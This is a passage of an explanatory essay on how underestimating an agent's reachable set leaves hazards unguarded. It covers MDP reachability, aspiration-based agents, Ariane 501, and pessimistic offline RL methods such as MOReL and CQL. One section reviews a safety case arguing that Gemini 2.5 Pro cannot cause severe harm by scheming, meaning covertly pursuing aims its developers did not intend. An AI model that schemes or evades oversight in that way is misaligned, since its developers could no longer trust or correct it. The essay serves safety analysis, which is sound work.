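# Safety costs of underestimating which outcomes a learned agent can reach

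## What does it mean to estimate which outcomes an agent can reach?

In control theory and reinforcement learning, an agent's reachable set is the set of outcomes its behaviour can bring about. An outcome may be a state of the world (a robot standing in a stairwell) or a vector of totals accumulated along the way (an expected cost of 40 euros together with 12 delivered parcels). Almost nobody knows this set exactly for a system of any size, so designers, and in some designs the agents themselves, work from an estimate. The estimate may come from a model of the environment, a function learned from data, or a test campaign. People use it to decide which goals make sense and which dangers need a safeguard. The estimate can be too small and omit a harmful outcome, in which case nobody puts a safeguard in place and the agent may still reach that outcome.

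### States, actions, policies and values

Most of the theory describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) introduces MDPs with the example of a robot on a grid. The robot's coordinates are the state, and its actions include moves in the four compass directions. A "move east" action occasionally moves the robot north instead. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic or random, and it may depend on the current state alone or also on a memory of earlier events.

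To compare policies, one attaches a number to every transition, such as money spent or apples gained, and adds the numbers up over an episode. The value V(s) of a policy is the total that it gathers on average from state s onwards. The Q-function is the same thing with the first action fixed: Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

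Q(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [number received on the way to s′ + V(s′)]

V(s) = average of Q(s, a) over the actions that the policy picks in s

For the policy that maximizes the total, a maximum over actions replaces the second average. If episodes always end, one can solve the equations backwards from the last step.

Usually the number is a reward, but the equations don't require higher numbers to be better. If arriving at a target state counts as 1 and everything else counts as 0, the expected total is the probability of reaching the target. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on probabilistic programs, makes this exact by adding a dead-end state and sending every transition out of the target into it, so that an arrival counts only once.

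Suppose a robot starts at A and can go through B and C to D, which its designers do not want it to enter. At A, B and C it can either advance or stop. Advancing succeeds with probability 0.9, and the episode ends if the robot stops or fails to advance. With D as the target, we can work backwards to find that Q(C, advance) is 0.9, Q(B, advance) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and Q(A, advance) is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The robot's chance of reaching D from A is therefore at most 0.729 under any policy.

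### The reachable set

Fix a starting state, a class of policies Π, a time limit of H steps and a probability threshold δ. An outcome x belongs to the reachable set if at least one policy in Π reaches x within H steps with probability above δ. In symbols,

R(Π, H, δ) = { x : sup over π in Π of Pr(π reaches x within H steps) > δ }

where "sup" is the largest value, or the ceiling that the values approach if none is largest. The ingredients are standard. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the probability of reaching a set of target states in a bounded number of steps under a given policy, the same probability after a fixed first action, and the maximum over all policies.

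In the robot example, changing any symbol in the definition can change whether the hazard D is in the set. With H = 2, D is outside the set because reaching it takes three steps. With H = 3, it is inside for δ = 0.7 and outside for δ = 0.75. Better motors that raise the success rate of each step to 0.95 raise the probability of reaching D to 0.857, which puts D in the set even for δ = 0.75. If the robot keeps its original motors but can retry a failed step from where it was, increasing H from 3 to 4 raises the probability from 0.729 to 0.948. If Π contains only policies that never advance from B, the probability of reaching D is zero at any H.

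How much the choice of Π affects the estimate depends on the problem. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) takes the supremum over deterministic policies that look only at the current state. This restriction doesn't lower the largest expected total in a finite world where no state recurs, but it can matter a great deal when there is a safety limit. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) considers agents that must reach a target while keeping the risk of entering a forbidden state under a bound. It proves that policies whose rule may change from step to step can achieve a higher reach probability than fixed-rule policies, by a margin arbitrarily close to one. An analyst who searched only fixed-rule policies could therefore estimate a probability near zero when the correct value is near one.

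The claim "the agent cannot reach D" is incomplete unless it specifies which policies, how much time, what probability and which environment it assumes. People often leave these out, so two engineers can disagree about reachability even when they agree on all the facts.

The estimated reachable set is the set of outcomes that a model, a learned function or a test campaign indicates are reachable. A missed outcome is one that is reachable but absent from this set. A hazard is an outcome that the designers want to prevent or at least notice, and a guard is either a constraint that blocks a hazard or a monitor that reports it. A route is a sequence of actions and events that leads to an outcome. The robot has only one route to D, but most real hazards can be reached by many routes.

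*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes forward reachable sets, computed from the initial states, from backward reachable sets, computed back from a target. For the robot with δ = 0.8, the backward reachable set of D contains B and C but not A.

### Why an agent would need the estimate

A conventional reinforcement learning agent can work without estimating its reachable set, because it tries to increase its reward regardless of how high the reward could go. Some safety researchers distrust this approach, and their alternative builds the reachable set into the agent.

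SatisfIA, a research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research under Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that do not maximise an objective function, out of concern that doing so is unsafe unless the function perfectly matches what people want. Instead, the agent is given a range of acceptable outcomes, called an aspiration. For a climate-managing system, the aspiration might be to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. This leaves many acceptable courses of action, so the agent can pick a safer one. But it can only aim for a range if it knows that some policy would achieve an outcome within it, and it must establish this again after every step.

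Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, work out the simplest case, in which an agent must make the expected total of a single metric equal a target value. The agent computes the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy could achieve, and these bound the feasibility interval. When the agent's model of the world is right, a decision rule that meets the target exists if and only if the target lies in this interval. This is because no policy has an expected total outside the interval, and the agent can meet any target inside it by tossing a suitably weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising the metric throughout.

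The coin toss is a terrible way to behave, as Heitzig and his co-authors say. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect and get the average exactly right. Their actual algorithm uses the intervals in a less extreme way, as their example of a household robot that shops for apples shows.

The robot can walk to the market, take public transport, or stay at home. Walking always works, while public transport gets it there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home without apples. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The calculation works backwards from the market, where the feasibility interval for the expected number of apples is 3 to 6. Walking keeps that interval, public transport multiplies it by 2/3 to give 2 to 4, and staying at home gives 0. The feasibility interval at the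 start of the day therefore runs from 0 to 6.

Suppose the household wants 2.5 apples on average. For each action, the robot moves the target to the nearest value that the action allows, which is 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying in. It then picks two candidate actions, one at or below the target and one at or above it, and mixes them. If the candidates are staying in and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, which gives 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If it takes public transport instead, the target is a quarter of the way up the interval from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, it aims a quarter of the way up the interval there, at 3.75. It reaches the market with probability 2/3, so the average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. The robot relies on an interval at every step, and the guarantee no longer holds if that interval is wrong.

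Heitzig and colleagues note that a designer could deliberately compute the intervals from two more moderate reference policies, rather than from the true minimum and maximum, to keep the agent away from extreme actions. For example, "stay at home" and "walk, then buy one pack" give expected totals of 0 and 3, so the estimated interval is 0 to 3 and a request for five apples looks impossible. But the agent can still buy the second pack, so the true interval is still 0 to 6, and everything above 3 is a missed outcome.

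Expected totals also don't show how much individual outcomes vary. An agent with an expected total of 3 apples might collect three every time, or it might collect six half the time and none the other half. An agent whose aspirations all lie between 0 and 3 could therefore, in principle, still collect six. Anyone worried about a particular event should include that event in the metric.

### Several metrics at once

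Real tasks involve more than one metric. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to d metrics. A policy now produces a vector of d expected totals, and a state's feasibility set contains every vector that some policy can attain from that state. The aspiration becomes a convex region in the same space, such as "ten oranges or apples in all, at no more than one euro per item".

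This scheme also covers events. If a metric is 1 when an episode ends in a certain set of states and 0 otherwise, its expected total is the probability of ending in those states. An aspiration can then include the constraint that the probability of an undesirable event stays below some β. Such metrics also connect the feasibility set to the reachable set. If "reached D" is the only metric for the robot on the way from A to D, the feasibility interval at A is 0 to 0.729, and D is in the reachable set exactly when the top of that interval is above δ.

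Feasibility sets are convex polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons. Dima and colleagues prove that the corners come from deterministic, memoryless policies, so in principle one could find the set by listing all such policies and taking the convex hull of their results (the smallest convex region that contains them). The list is usually too long for this to be practical, since even 20 states with two actions each give more than a million policies.

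To get around this, they use a reference simplex. They choose d + 1 reference policies, compute the vector that each one attains, and take the convex hull of those vectors, which is an interval for one metric, a triangle for two, and a tetrahedron for three. The agent can reach each corner by following one of the reference policies, and every other point by mixing them. The simplex therefore lies inside the true feasibility set, provided the model that produced the vectors is right.

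The minimising and maximising policies give the whole interval when there is one metric, but with two metrics a triangle will usually leave out some reachable outcomes. The apple market shows this if we add prices, so that a pack costs three euros and the ride costs one euro whether or not it gets the robot there in time.

| Policy | Expected apples | Expected euros |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
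| Walk, one pack | 3 | 3 |
| Walk, two packs | 6 | 6 |
| Ride, one pack | 2 | 3 |
| Ride, two packs | 4 | 5 |

"Walk, one pack" lies on the line between staying at home and walking for two packs. The other four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no triangle drawn inside a quadrilateral can cover all of it. If the reference policies are staying at home, walking for two packs and riding for two packs, the triangle includes spending at most 2.5 euros for two apples. It therefore leaves out riding for a single pack, which costs 3 euros for two apples and is the most wasteful way the robot can spend its money.

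None of this is a flaw in the method of Dima and colleagues, because it isn't meant to find every reachable outcome. It searches for reference policies whose simplex contains one chosen point of the aspiration, and stops once it finds them. In their simulations with one to eight metrics, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 candidate policies on average. An agent that has to deliver what the user asked for needs to know some outcomes it can certainly attain, but it doesn't need the full list.

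### Inner and outer estimates

A reference simplex is an inner estimate, meaning that every outcome in it is reachable but some reachable outcomes may be missing. An outer estimate contains every reachable outcome, and possibly some that no policy can bring about.

Inner and outer estimates support different conclusions. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) states that if an inner estimate contains an unsafe state, the system violates its safety requirement. If an outer estimate contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. A hazard that appears in an outer estimate may be a false alarm, and one that is absent from an inner estimate may still be reachable. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) adds that having both is useful because the inner estimate shows how much slack the outer one has.

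Outer and inner estimates both have drawbacks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* reports that early outer methods for systems with neural-network controllers often overshot the true set by a wide margin, and an estimate that flags everything is not much help to a designer. Inner estimates are easy to start, since any successful trial adds a point, but completing them takes many trials. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) proves that roughly (e^(LT)/r)^n sampled trajectories suffice to cover a reachable set from the inside to accuracy r, where n is the number of dimensions, T the time horizon and L a bound on how fast nearby trajectories drift apart. Ignoring constants, with LT = 1 and r = 0.1, the formula gives about 740 samples in two dimensions and about 400 million in six. The same paper argues that the dependence on dimension and horizon is intrinsic,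 so a better proof will not remove it.

The distinction also applies to a single probability, where a lower bound corresponds to the inner estimate and an upper bound to the outer one. Value iteration, the standard way of solving the Bellman equations numerically, starts from a guess and improves it in repeated sweeps over all states. In the robot's example, if the initial guess is 1 for D and 0 for every other state, the value at C becomes 0.9 after one sweep, the value at B becomes 0.81 after two, and the value at A stays at 0 until the third sweep raises it to 0.729. Anyone who stops after two sweeps would wrongly conclude that D can't be reached from A. A second computation that starts with A, B and C at 1 as well gives upper bounds for A of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 after successive sweeps. After two sweeps, the two computations together give a range of 0 to 0.81 for the value at A, which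 is wide enough to be a reason to keep computing.

Until about a decade ago, popular verification software ran only the first of these two computations. As Brázdil and colleagues recount, the programs had no sound rule for stopping and could stop while their estimate was still far below the true value. Computing both bounds and stopping when they meet fixed this problem. But the common practice of sampling several policies and reporting the best result still gives only a lower bound on what the best possible policy could do, and sometimes a poor one.

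Some methods produce both bounds from data. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) divides a continuous space into regions and uses recorded samples to compute an inner and an outer estimate of the regions each action can lead to. In *From Global to Local* (2026), by contrast, deep reinforcement learning trains a network to approximate a function that is positive at exactly the states from which the system can safely reach a target in time. The resulting estimate can omit some of these states, if the network wrongly gives them values of zero or less, and can include other states by wrongly giving them positive values. It therefore can't be treated as an inner or outer estimate until someone has verified it.

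### The robot with a gap in its records

Now suppose the robot's designers do not know its transition probabilities and have only a log of past runs. The log contains enough attempts to go from A to B, and from C to D in runs that began at C, to estimate both success rates precisely, at 0.9 each. It contains no step from B to C. Learning a policy from a fixed log like this, with no new trials, is called offline reinforcement learning.

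If the missing step succeeds with unknown probability p, the best chance of reaching D from A is 0.9 × p × 0.9 = 0.81p. The log is compatible with any p from 0 to 1, so this chance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.81. An inner estimate includes only outcomes that the log shows are reachable, so it leaves D out. An outer estimate excludes only outcomes that the log rules out, so it includes D, with a chance of up to 0.81. The true chance is 0.729, but nobody in the example knows this.

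An ordinary learned Q-function returns a single number for Q(B, advance) rather than a range. The records provide no evidence about that number, so the training method determines it. Pessimistic methods, which deliberately lower the values of actions that the data do not cover, make it small. If it is 0, the Bellman equation propagates the 0 back to A and the estimate omits the hazard, even though a robot that kept advancing would enter D in almost three out of four runs.

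## Why is it unsafe to think an agent can reach less than it can?

Designers often choose safeguards by listing the hazards, striking out those outside the agent's estimated reachable set, and guarding against the rest. This is safe if the estimate includes every outcome the agent can reach. If the estimate is too small, the designers may strike out a hazard the agent can reach and leave it unguarded.

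Let Z be the listed hazards, R the reachable set and R̂ the estimated reachable set. The guards cover the hazards in both Z and R̂. The unguarded danger is

U = (Z ∩ R) \ R̂

which contains the hazards that are on the list, reachable, and missing from the estimate.

U can hold most of the risk even when the estimate is right about almost every hazard. Suppose the designers list 20 hazards, strike out 12 as unreachable and guard the other eight. Each of the eight would have a 1% probability of occurring without a guard, and the guards stop 99% of occurrences, which leaves 0.0008 expected occurrences. One of the 12 struck-out hazards is reachable and also has a 1% probability, so it adds 0.01 expected occurrences. The estimate is wrong about only one of the 20 hazards, but that hazard accounts for more than 90% of the expected occurrences.

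### Striking out hazards in safety cases

AI developers reason this way in some safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) provides templates for these arguments. In one template, the developer concedes that the system could cause serious harm but argues that restrictions prevent it. In another, the developer argues that the system can't cause serious harm however people modify or use it. This claim covers an enormous class of policies, but the evidence in the template's example is that the system refused forbidden requests in the scenarios testers tried. That evidence is much weaker than the claim needs, because it shows only what the system did in those scenarios.

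Google DeepMind made a more careful argument that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind claims that a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to do such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses.

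DeepMind's tests on proxy tasks provide evidence about whether the model has stealth and situational awareness, but they don't show that every route to severe harm requires these abilities. DeepMind relied on the literature and its own threat modelling for that claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds the same gap in an argument of this form. Its assessors were surprised that the argument did not prove that all pathways to harm need the two abilities, because safety engineers normally list the hazards and pathways first and then argue that the protection against each one is sufficient. The complete safety case, called the RobotCorp case, repaired the gap by going through the pathways and adding controls.

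### When a missed hazard does harm

A hazard in U does harm only if the deployed agent takes a route to it and no general guard stops the agent on the way. A general guard is a safeguard not designed for any particular hazard, such as an emergency stop, a person watching the robot, or a limit on how long it can run.

Reachability depends on the policy that is best at reaching the hazard, but the deployed agent may follow a very different one. In the earlier example, a robot that always advances enters the forbidden state D in 72.9% of runs. If the deployed robot tries to reach D in only one run out of ten and stops at B in the others, and an emergency stop prevents nine out of ten entries into D, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.729 × 0.1 = 0.00729 per run. If cautious training has taught the robot never to go past B, the probability of harm is zero, although D is still reachable.

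These factors can get worse while the estimate stays the same. A new task can give the robot a reason to advance more often. The designers may remove the emergency stop to save money, because they have listed the hazards it protects against as out of reach.

### Why the error lasts

The designers ruled D out, so they have no monitor there. A monitor would report the robot's first entry, and they could then correct their estimate. Without one, if the robot enters D and comes out undamaged, the log may show only a run that took slightly longer than usual. If staff notice one such entry in 50, the robot will enter D 50 times on average before anyone has a reason to doubt the estimate.

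Something similar happens with self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads have to report disengagements, times when the safety driver takes over or the car detects a problem and hands over control. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that these records miss dangerous situations that neither the car nor the driver recognised and that, by luck, had no visible consequence. The paper adds that better driving software probably makes safety drivers less able to step in when needed. The reported rate of disengagements can therefore fall partly because drivers notice fewer problems.

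A log with no entries into D looks the same whether the robot stayed out or nobody was watching, so people can mistake missing records for evidence that the estimate is right. (How much a series of clean trials proves when somebody is watching is a separate calculation.)

Testing doesn't necessarily help, because the testers may share the mistaken belief. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist of reasons a developer should doubt an inability argument, one of which is that an evaluation cited as evidence of inability was itself built on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability. The robot's testers would make this mistake if they ended every trial at B because they thought nothing could happen beyond it.

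An overestimate of what an agent can reach is easier to correct than an underestimate, because the designers can see the resources an unneeded safeguard uses and ask whether it is still necessary.

### Comparing the costs of the two errors

Suppose a guard costs c and would avert a loss L if the hazard occurred. Without the guard, the expected loss is pL, where p is the probability that the hazard occurs during the period the guard would cover. The guard is therefore worth having when pL > c, or

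p > c/L

Weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies it to choices such as whether a governor should evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane.

With c = 100 and L = 1,000,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Designers who install an unneeded guard waste 100, but they lose 1,000,000 if they leave it out and the hazard occurs. The robot causes harm with probability 0.00729, about 73 times the threshold, so designers who leave out the guard accept an expected loss of 7,290 per run to save 100.

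The rule also constrains the threshold δ in the definition of the reachable set. With δ = 0.75, even a perfectly accurate analysis leaves D out, which is a poor reason to leave a million-euro hazard unguarded. Designers who plan to ignore every outcome below δ need to set δ no higher than c/L for each hazard, so a worse hazard needs a lower δ. They also need to calculate the probability over the whole period of use, because a hazard with a one-in-a-million chance per run passes the 1-in-10,000 threshold after about a hundred runs.

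If designers estimate the probability as exactly zero, discovering a larger potential loss can't change their decision, because zero times any loss is zero. Suppose they instead estimate 1 in 100,000 and decide against the guard. If they later discover that the loss would be 100 million, the probability above which the guard is worthwhile falls to 1 in a million. Their estimate is now above that threshold, so they can see that they need the guard.

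Yes/no weather forecasts have the same problem. Palmer and Richardson compared a single high-resolution forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability, for predicting whether rain over Europe in the summer of 2014 would exceed a threshold. For users whose precautions cost either very little or a lot relative to the loss they would prevent, the single forecast was no more useful than knowing how often such rain normally falls. Users with a very low ratio of cost to loss do better by always taking the precaution than by taking it only when the forecast predicts rain. A list that marks each hazard as reachable or unreachable is also a yes/no forecast, and the ratio is very low for catastrophic hazards that are cheap to guard against.

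### Why "impossible" is rarely zero

Even an excellent argument that a hazard is out of reach doesn't make its probability zero, because the argument might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

When a report concludes that X is impossible, we learn only that P(X | A) = 0, so the last term remains. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

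With c = 100 and L = 1,000,000, a one-in-a-million chance is too low to justify a guard, so the formula doesn't require guarding against everything. But suppose the hazard would have a 1-in-20 chance of occurring if the argument were wrong. Striking out the hazard would then make sense only if the argument's chance of being wrong were below 1 in 500, which is a demanding standard. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations, where people have strong reasons to get the arithmetic right. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals.

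Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can lower a probability estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate at or near zero has little or no room to fall. They also point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. Two analyses of the same incomplete log are not independent, because the same gap can cause errors in both.

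Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, a sufficiently large imagined disaster can justify prohibiting almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny. This reply works only for hazards with such probabilities. For other hazards, the objection is weaker because c/L depends on c, the cost of the precaution. A guard that costs 100 needs much less justification than abandoning the whole project, which costs far more.

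The cost of a monitor includes responding to its false alarms. Suppose a hazard occurs once in a million runs and its monitor raises a false alarm once in a thousand. Staff then answer about a thousand false alarms for every real event. If each false alarm costs 100, the total is 100,000, well below a loss of 1,000,000 from the hazard. If each costs 2,000, the total is 2,000,000, and the monitor costs more than it saves. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, proves a more general version: as events become vanishingly rare, a warning system has a lower expected loss than doing nothing only if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur.

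But the answer changes if the aim is to avoid very large total losses rather than to minimise the average loss. Stephenson's example has one freezing day a month on average and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the system raises a false alarm on 8% of the days without frost. An extreme quantile of the monthly loss is lowest when it does so on 23% of those days, which by his formula raises the share of freezing days that get a warning from about 47% to about 75%. Designers who worry mainly about disasters therefore have a reason to guard against more hazards than the simple c/L rule recommends.

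### "Conservative" changes sign with use

Whether it is cautious to estimate less than the evidence might support depends on what the estimate is for, although people often call such estimates conservative.

| The estimate lists | People use it to | If it leaves out something that belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions | Permit actions | The agent loses an option |
| Attainable goals | Accept requests | The agent refuses a request it could meet |
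| Reachable hazards | Assign guards | The hazard has no guard |

*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that underestimating the set of safe actions can do little harm. Its toy model is a hovering craft with one state variable and one control. An action is safe in a given state if the craft can still avoid failure forever afterwards. The craft follows a nominal policy, the rule it would use if safety were no concern, whenever the current estimate of the safe set allows it. Otherwise, it takes the nearest allowed action.

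After 20 episodes, the estimated safe set was 43% too small, but the craft's actions differed from those of the best safe policy by only 2% of the control range on average and by 10% at most. The estimate was accurate near the actions that the nominal policy chose, and the missing safe actions were mostly ones the craft did not need. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the nominal policy with one that chose actions at random, every safe action mattered. The craft explored more widely, and the estimate ended up only 9% too small.

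This is one toy system with fixed nominal policies, and Massiani and colleagues say that the region where accuracy matters moves when the policy changes. The craft also failed four times in the 20 episodes, and the algorithm recorded each failure and used it to correct the estimate. Designers who removed a hazard from their list and didn't monitor it might have no such record. If a list of reachable hazards omitted 43% of them, those hazards would have no guard, and no nominal policy would guarantee that the agent avoids those in particular.

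*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapts conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. This is cautious when the value is a reward, because the agent avoids actions whose benefits it can't confirm, but it makes unfamiliar actions look safe when the value is the probability of a catastrophic failure. The paper therefore reverses the sign of the term that lowers the estimates, so that the method overestimates the probability of failure. The agent draws an action from its policy, checks whether the estimated failure probability is below a threshold, and draws again if it is not. In five simulated robot domains, this reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods.

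For the robot with a gap in its records, pushing the estimate upward could raise Q(B, advance) to 0.9, the highest value consistent with the log. The designers would then keep D on their list.

An inner estimate of a reachable set includes only outcomes the agent can reach, so it can show that a goal is achievable. Showing that a hazard can't occur requires an outer estimate, which includes every outcome the agent can reach. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik, 2022) computes both for vehicles whose controls have partly failed. It starts from the undamaged vehicle's reachable set and bounds how far the damage could change the vehicle's path. Shrinking the set by this bound gives places the damaged vehicle can certainly reach, which it needs to plan a way home. Expanding the set by the bound covers every place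 it might end up, which other vehicles need to avoid a collision. If they used the shrunken set instead, they could steer into the damaged vehicle's path.

Using one estimate for both promises is a mistake. The apple-buying robot's estimated interval of 0 to 3 was good enough for promising 2.5 apples, but not for promising that its expected total could never exceed 3.

Statisticians can make this mistake too. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* examines which prior beliefs lead to the most pessimistic conclusion about a car that has driven many miles without a fatality. The worst prior for judging confidence that the fatality rate is below some bound differs from the worst prior for judging the expected rate. An assessor who uses one of these priors to make the other judgment can only err by being too optimistic.

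### Ariane 501

Engineers ruled out a hazard in this way before the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

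The software converted several 64-bit floating-point numbers into 16-bit integers, and a number too large for the 16-bit format would cause an error. The engineers had checked for this risk, found seven vulnerable variables, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that the values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They also had a reason to limit the number of protections, since each one added to the computer's workload, which the project had capped at 80%.

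One of the three was horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The judgment was correct for Ariane 4, because that rocket's early trajectory could not push the variable past the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the variable exceeded the limit on an ordinary flight.

The rocket had a backup unit as a general safeguard, but it ran identical software and had already failed for the same reason. The specification required each unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That made sense for a random hardware fault with a healthy backup available, but here it shut down two healthy units. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The calculation that caused the failure had no purpose on Ariane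 5 after lift-off, but the project had kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

The Ariane 5 failure followed the same steps, although no learned agent was involved. The engineers listed the hazards, dismissed three because they judged them out of reach, and then used the system on a flight where that judgment was false. The mistake was also hard to find. The board found no justification for the decision in the source code and no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the equipment tests did not include it. The full flight simulations used a software model instead of the real unit. According to the board, a ground test that fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the fault.

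## How does cautious training on recorded data make the estimate too small?

Designers who train an agent offline usually choose pessimistic (or "conservative") methods, because training often fails without them. These methods do little damage when the learned values are used only to choose actions, but anyone who uses the same values to estimate what the agent can reach will miss some outcomes.

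### Why offline learning needs pessimism

Q-learning, the method behind most of these agents, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward received plus the highest Q-value in the next state. That maximum includes actions nobody has tried, and a neural network's output for those is only a guess. Some guesses are too high, and taking the maximum selects them. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 0 and the errors in their estimates are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest of the ten estimates then averages 0.82, and the Bellman equation passes this error back to every state that leads there.

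An agent that can still experiment would try the overrated action, get no reward, and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't test the action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that even a simple table of Q-values has this problem, because the entry for an untried action keeps its random starting value, and if that value is high, it can be picked as the maximum.

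*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured these errors by comparing the values that several algorithms predicted for their own policies with the returns the policies earned. One common precaution is to train several Q-functions and use the lowest estimate. On three datasets for a simulated hopping robot, the lower of the two estimates from a pair of Q-functions was too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion. With 20 Q-functions, the lowest estimate was still too high by between about 2,500 and 885,000.

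The problem remains when an agent learns a model of the environment and plans in it. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) tried this without safeguards on four simulated robots. For three of them, performance could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of policy improvement, apparently because the planner was exploiting mistakes in the model.

The general remedy is to subtract a penalty Γ that is large where the data are thin:

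pessimistic Q(s, a) = estimated Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

The robot's log lacks the step from B to C. If a network correctly estimates that Q(B, advance) is 0.81, subtracting a penalty of 1 for a completely untried action gives −0.19, and D looks unreachable.

### Sending unknown steps to a dead end

Kidambi and colleagues' own method, MOReL, learns a model of the transition probabilities and then alters it. It adds an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which costs it κ at every step. If the data can't guarantee that the model is accurate for a state-action pair, the pair counts as unknown, and the altered probabilities are

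P(s′ | s, a) = 1 for s′ = HALT and 0 for every other s′, if (s, a) is unknown

P(s′ | s, a) = the learned probability, if (s, a) is known

In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks to predict the next state and treat a state-action pair as unknown when the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

The robot's advances from A and C are known steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.9. Advancing from B is unknown, so it leads to HALT in the altered model. That model therefore gives a probability of 0.9 × 0 × 0.9 = 0 for reaching D from A, while the true probability is 0.729. Any value from 0 to 0.81 is consistent with the log, but MOReL keeps only the lowest.

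The estimate can be too small even when the learned model is right. Kidambi and colleagues note that their test may flag a pair whose prediction is accurate, because it checks whether that accuracy can be guaranteed. Suppose the model generalises from the steps at A and C and predicts a success rate of 0.9 at B. Planning in the unaltered model would give the correct 0.729, but MOReL discards the prediction if the four networks disagree too much about B.

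They also prove how far the pessimistic value of a policy can be from its true value. It can be too high only by error terms that shrink as the data grow. It can be too low by those terms plus

E[γ^T] × the full range of possible values

Here T is the time at which the policy first takes an unknown action, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. A robot that always advances reaches B at time 1 with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.95, E[γ^T] is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so under the theorem the underestimate can be as large as 85.5% of the range. Only data on the step from B will reduce this term, so more records of the steps at A and C won't help.

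This construction is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode at an unknown state-action pair instead of applying a large penalty, which is equivalent to planning in a model like MOReL's. Its formula also assigns probability 0 to every real next state after an unknown pair.

### Penalising actions outside the data

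Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, needs no model of the environment. It trains the Q-function to satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded steps while keeping Q low elsewhere. In its basic form, training minimises

α × [average of Q(s, a) over actions drawn from μ] + ½ × [average of (Q(s, a) − target)² over recorded steps]

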